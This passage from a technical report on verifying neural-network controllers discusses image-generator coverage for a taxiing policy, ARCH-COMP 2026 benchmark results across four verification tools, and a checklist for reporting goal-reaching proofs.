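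The training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather conditions and times of day to future work. The generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the latent range, so they narrowed the range from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], which removed some images from the claim.

Katz and colleagues measured how well the generator covers the training images by computing the closest image it can produce to each one. The generator's recall is the share of training images that are within a chosen distance of their closest generated image. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing a single pixel from white to black. Measuring recall exposed a problem with another generator, which seemed to produce only views from between the dashes on the centre line. A proof based on that generator would have left out many ordinary views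 of the runway.

High recall still doesn't prove that the policy works for the training images, because the closest generated image is usually slightly different and the policy may respond differently to it. Katz and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding small pixel changes to the verified set. The practical value of a proof for an image-based policy depends on which images it covers, where the training images came from, and how far the generator's images are from real ones.

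### How large the verified systems are

The 2026 ARCH-COMP competition shows what current tools can prove. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the four tools' verdicts hardly changed. A fifth tool, NNV, also took part in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

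Six of the benchmarks require the system to reach a goal or settle in a target range. The table gives each proof's time in seconds, and a dash means the tool reported no proof.

| Task | State variables | Hidden units | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | not stated | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | false |
| TORA, tanh network | 4 | 60 | 10 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
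| TORA, sigmoid network | 4 | 60 | 10 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 128 | 30 | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | – |
| Navigation, robustly trained network | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | – | – |
| CartPole | 4 | not stated | 500 | 227.2, smaller initial set | – | – | – |

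The control steps for immrax are only nominal, because it assumes continuous control for every task.

Some of these proofs cover less than the table suggests. For CartPole, CORA used an initial set only 40% as wide in each of the four dimensions, which is about 2.6% of the original volume. JuliaReach could prove the Quadrotor claim only for an initial set 100 times narrower in six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the volume. In simulations, the Unicycle reaches its goal only at the last moment of the ten seconds allowed, so a slightly slower car could miss the deadline.

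A proof may be available for one version of a problem but not for another. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the Quadrotor task in continuous time, but no tool proved the discrete-time version in the CLIPPER experiments.

The two Navigation networks are the same size and do the same task. The robust one was trained using sets of possible states instead of single points, which reduced CORA's time from nearly seven minutes to about two seconds. The number of units alone therefore does not reliably predict how hard a proof will be.

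The competition's networks have at most 1,000 units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The Quadrotor network has roughly 9,000 weights if all 12 state variables are inputs, whereas robot policies that work from camera images and written instructions can have billions. Even the taxiing policy receives images reduced to 128 numbers from colour originals of 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 numbers.

A proof may therefore cover only a smaller version of the network that engineers want to use. The verified controller for the docking spacecraft, for example, had 20 units per layer instead of the original 256. The proof applies to the spacecraft only if the smaller network controls it.

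### What a report of the proof should state

The competition still describes its requirements in plain text, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a standard format would make them clearer. For example, the Quadrotor must bring its altitude into a range and keep it there, but the requirement doesn't include a deadline for doing so. Results can be unclear too. For an avoidance task called Attitude Control, the results table lists immrax's verdict as "falsified", but the accompanying text describes the claim as verified.

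A report of a goal-reaching proof should state:

- the exact formula, including whether all runs must arrive together and whether they must stay;
- the initial set, goal set, avoid set and deadline in seconds, with any starts that the proof leaves out;
- the network's weights and number format, and any processing of its inputs and outputs;
- the equations, the permitted disturbances and the evidence for the bound on model error;
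- the control period, the delay, and whether the proof covers the time between samples;
- what the policy observes, and which sensor errors or images the proof covers;
- the tool, its version and tolerances, and any step that relies on sampling instead of proof;
- how far inside the goal, and how long before the deadline, the proof guarantees that every run arrives.
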